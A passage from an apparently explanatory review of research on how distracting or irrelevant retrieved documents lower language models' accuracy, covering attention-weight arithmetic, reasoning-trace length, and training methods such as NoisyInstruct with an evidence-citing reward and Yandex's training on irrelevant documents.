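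The two sets of results can both be right. Shakespeare obviously has nothing to do with a mathematics problem, so a model can dismiss it in a line. A hard negative might contain the answer, so the model has reason to examine it, and may make a mistake each time it does. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that traces were longer with more similar distractors. The length of a trace is therefore a poor guide to its quality, since skipping checks and spending time on distractors can both lower accuracy.

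A better experiment would take reasoning traces written with hard negatives in the context, cut them off at several points, and make the model answer immediately. If earlier cuts gave better answers, the later reasoning would be causing errors. If the answers were already wrong at the first cut, the extra length would only be a symptom of the errors.

Lee and colleagues also tested agents, which act in several steps and use tools, by giving their models a retriever and a calculator. These tools raised scores without noise, but with any of the three kinds of noise the agents did worse than the same models without tools. The researchers suggest that agents rely on what their tools return and carry early mistakes into later steps, but they did not test this explanation separately.

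In *TRIO* (2026), Search-R1, a model trained to search while it reasons, gave exactly the right answer to 15.3% of MuSiQue questions when noise replaced one of its five retrieved passages, but only 1.4% when noise replaced three. Replacing passages also removes evidence, so missing information could explain the drop. On Bamboogle, another set of multi-hop questions, going from one replaced passage to three lowered its score only from 19.2% to 16.0%. The other methods lost at most about 2 points on MuSiQue, but most had started below 7%, so their scores could not fall far.

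### How a few hard negatives can take most of the attention

One possible reason for these errors lies in attention, the mechanism by which a language model decides how much each earlier part of the text contributes to its next step. The model computes a match score *s* for each part and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

*w*<sub>i</sub> = e<sup>*s*<sub>i</sub></sup> / (e<sup>*s*<sub>1</sub></sup> + e<sup>*s*<sub>2</sub></sup> + … + e<sup>*s*<sub>n</sub></sup>)

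The exponentials turn small differences in score into large differences in weight. A passage that scores 1 below the gold passage gets 37% of its weight, while one that scores 8 below gets 0.03%.

Suppose the weather report on Marn is among 1,000 random passages that each score 8 below it. If we set the report's score to 0, it contributes e<sup>0</sup> = 1 to the sum. The next table shows how the report's weight changes when reports on other floods, each scoring 1 below it, replace some of the random passages.

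| Other passages | Sum of the exponentials | Weight of the gold passage |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random | 1 + 0.34 | 0.75 |
| 990 random, 10 hard negatives | 1 + 0.33 + 3.68 | 0.20 |
| 900 random, 100 hard negatives | 1 + 0.30 + 36.79 | 0.03 |

The weather report keeps three quarters of the weight among a thousand random passages, but ten flood reports are enough to remove most of it. Adding another ninety removes less, because less remains. This would explain why the first hard negatives do the most harm in *The First Drop of Ink*.

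The calculation is only an illustration, since the size of the effect depends heavily on the scores. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gao and colleagues measured gaps of about 2 to 3 for hard negatives and 7 to 10 for repeated filler sentences. If the flood reports score 2.5 below the gold passage instead of 1, the gold passage's weight is 0.46 with ten reports and 0.11 with a hundred. This decline is gentler, though still steepest at the start.

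Attention weight is also an imperfect guide to accuracy. A model computes many sets of weights at every step, and only a few seem to help find evidence. A gold passage with a weight of 0.2 may still determine the answer if the other passages don't agree on a different one. When Gao and colleagues changed the attention formula to favour the highest scores, which should have helped the gold passage, accuracy fell.

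Lee and colleagues tested whether attention was related to errors in Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, using counting questions by Gema and colleagues. When the model answered wrongly, it had given far more strong attention to the distracting statements than when it answered correctly. This result links attention to actual mistakes, which the calculation can't do. But it doesn't establish which came first, since the model may have attended to a distractor because it was already going to use it. The counting questions are also short, with far less competing text than a prompt containing a thousand passages.

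### Rewarding the right answer and the right evidence

Lee and colleagues tried to make the models more robust with a prompt designed to help them find information in long inputs, and with three methods that automatically rewrite or organise the input. None gave a consistent improvement. The automatic methods removed only some of the noise and sometimes discarded information that the model needed.

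They then built a training set, NoisyInstruct, from a public collection of questions on subjects such as mathematics, science and programming. Some questions stand alone, while others come with a distractor, a hint or both. The hints give useful background but not the answer.

The researchers compared three ways of training on this set. In the simplest, the model learns to imitate written answers. The other two use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to the same question, another model grades them, and training makes the better ones more likely. One of these rewards only a correct final answer. The other also gives a reward, called RARE, when the model copies or paraphrases the helpful information into a marked part of its response.

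The second reward exists because a correct answer can come from a lucky guess or from memory, and rewarding such an answer doesn't teach the model which document to use. The table shows the harmonic mean over all eleven datasets for Qwen3-4B.

| Training | Random documents | Unrelated chats | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7 | 34.8 | 24.6 |
| Imitation of written answers | 21.2 | 21.7 | 16.7 |
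| Reward for correct answers | 38.1 | 39.2 | 31.5 |
| Reward for correct answers and helpful information | about 45 | 40.8 | 33.4 |

(The figure of about 45 is recalculated from the eleven separate scores, because the average in the paper does not match them.)

Imitation made the model much worse, which Lee and colleagues attribute to its losing existing abilities. With hard negatives, the reward for correct answers brought 6.9 of the 8.8 points gained, and the reward for helpful information added the other 1.9. This second reward raised the score on graduate science from 29.5 to 36.8, but the model did slightly better without it on MuSiQue and AIME. With random documents, most of the gain from this second reward came from a single logic dataset, where the score doubled.

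The gains also varied between models. With hard negatives, the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B improved only from 41.6 to 44.4. The harmonic mean again exaggerates the gain for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, whose score rose fourfold, from 6.3 to 25.6. Its ordinary average rose from 26.8 to 42.4, which is still a large gain.

Before training, Qwen3-4B scored well below Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a similar model that scored 32.7 with hard negatives in the main test without extra training. The training therefore raised Qwen3-4B to a level that the similar model had already reached.

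It is also unclear how much of the improvement is resistance to noise. The trained model did better on questions without noise too, which Lee and colleagues present as a further benefit of their method. It could equally mean that the model became better at answering questions in general. The paper does not include a second model trained on the same questions without the distractors, which would separate the two explanations.

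During training with the extra reward, the share of reasoning traces that followed a distractor fell steadily, which is some evidence that the model learned to use better sources. But in one printed response to a question on quantum physics, the part reserved for helpful information contains the model's own calculation and nothing from a document. A grader that accepts such text may be rewarding a clear summary instead of a search for evidence.

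### Whether the training works on new kinds of distractor

Lee and colleagues checked that their training and test questions did not overlap and that the texts were only weakly similar, which rules out simple memorisation. However, both sets use the same three kinds of noise, and the researchers generated the hard negatives for both by the same procedure, so a model could learn to recognise how a language model writes an irrelevant document.

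The three retrieval datasets allow a partial check on whether the model learned to spot generated text, because they came with their own hard negatives. Training with both rewards raised Qwen3-4B's scores on them by only 3 to 4 points, compared with 11 and 16 points on mathematics and science, where Gemini wrote the distractors. The model had probably improved at mathematics and science in general, since its scores there also rose by about 10 points with random documents. This is a simpler explanation for the larger gains, although they also fit the suspicion that it learned to spot generated text.

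Training can also create this weakness. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report from Yandex, describes a model trained on many questions whose answers were in the accompanying documents. Its scores on standard long-context benchmarks rose, but it came to rely too heavily on whatever documents it received.

The Yandex team measured this with factual questions that the model had to answer from memory. Each prompt began with four solved examples. The team compared prompts without documents to prompts where each example came with documents that supported its answer and the final question came with related documents that did not contain the answer. The irrelevant documents lowered scores by 30 to 40%. After the team added training questions with irrelevant documents, the loss was 10%. These losses are relative, so a model that scored 70% without documents would score 42% to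 49% with them before the extra training, and 63% after it.

Part of the original loss may come from the examples. All four have the answer in their documents, so a reader could reasonably expect to find the fifth answer there too. Repeating the test with one or two examples whose documents are useless would show how much of the loss came from this expectation.

The skill Yandex trained also differs from the one most retrieval tests require. Its model had to set the documents aside and use its memory, whereas a model asked about the flood at Marn has to find the one document that matters. Training a model to disregard documents could make it ignore good evidence. There is no sign of this in Yandex's model, which matched the best of the competing models on questions about financial reports spread across 128,000 tokens.

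Training on GSM-DC produced large gains, but the test problems were built from the same templates as the training problems. *Reasoning Shift* found that prompting and targeted fine-tuning had only a limited effect on robustness to irrelevant text.

A direct test would leave one kind of distractor out of training. An experimenter could train a model with random documents and unrelated chats, then test it on false chains like the one about *Road Blaster*, or on the clause about small kiwis. The results would show that the model had learned to judge relevance only if the drop in score caused by these new distractors shrank by more than its score on clean questions rose.
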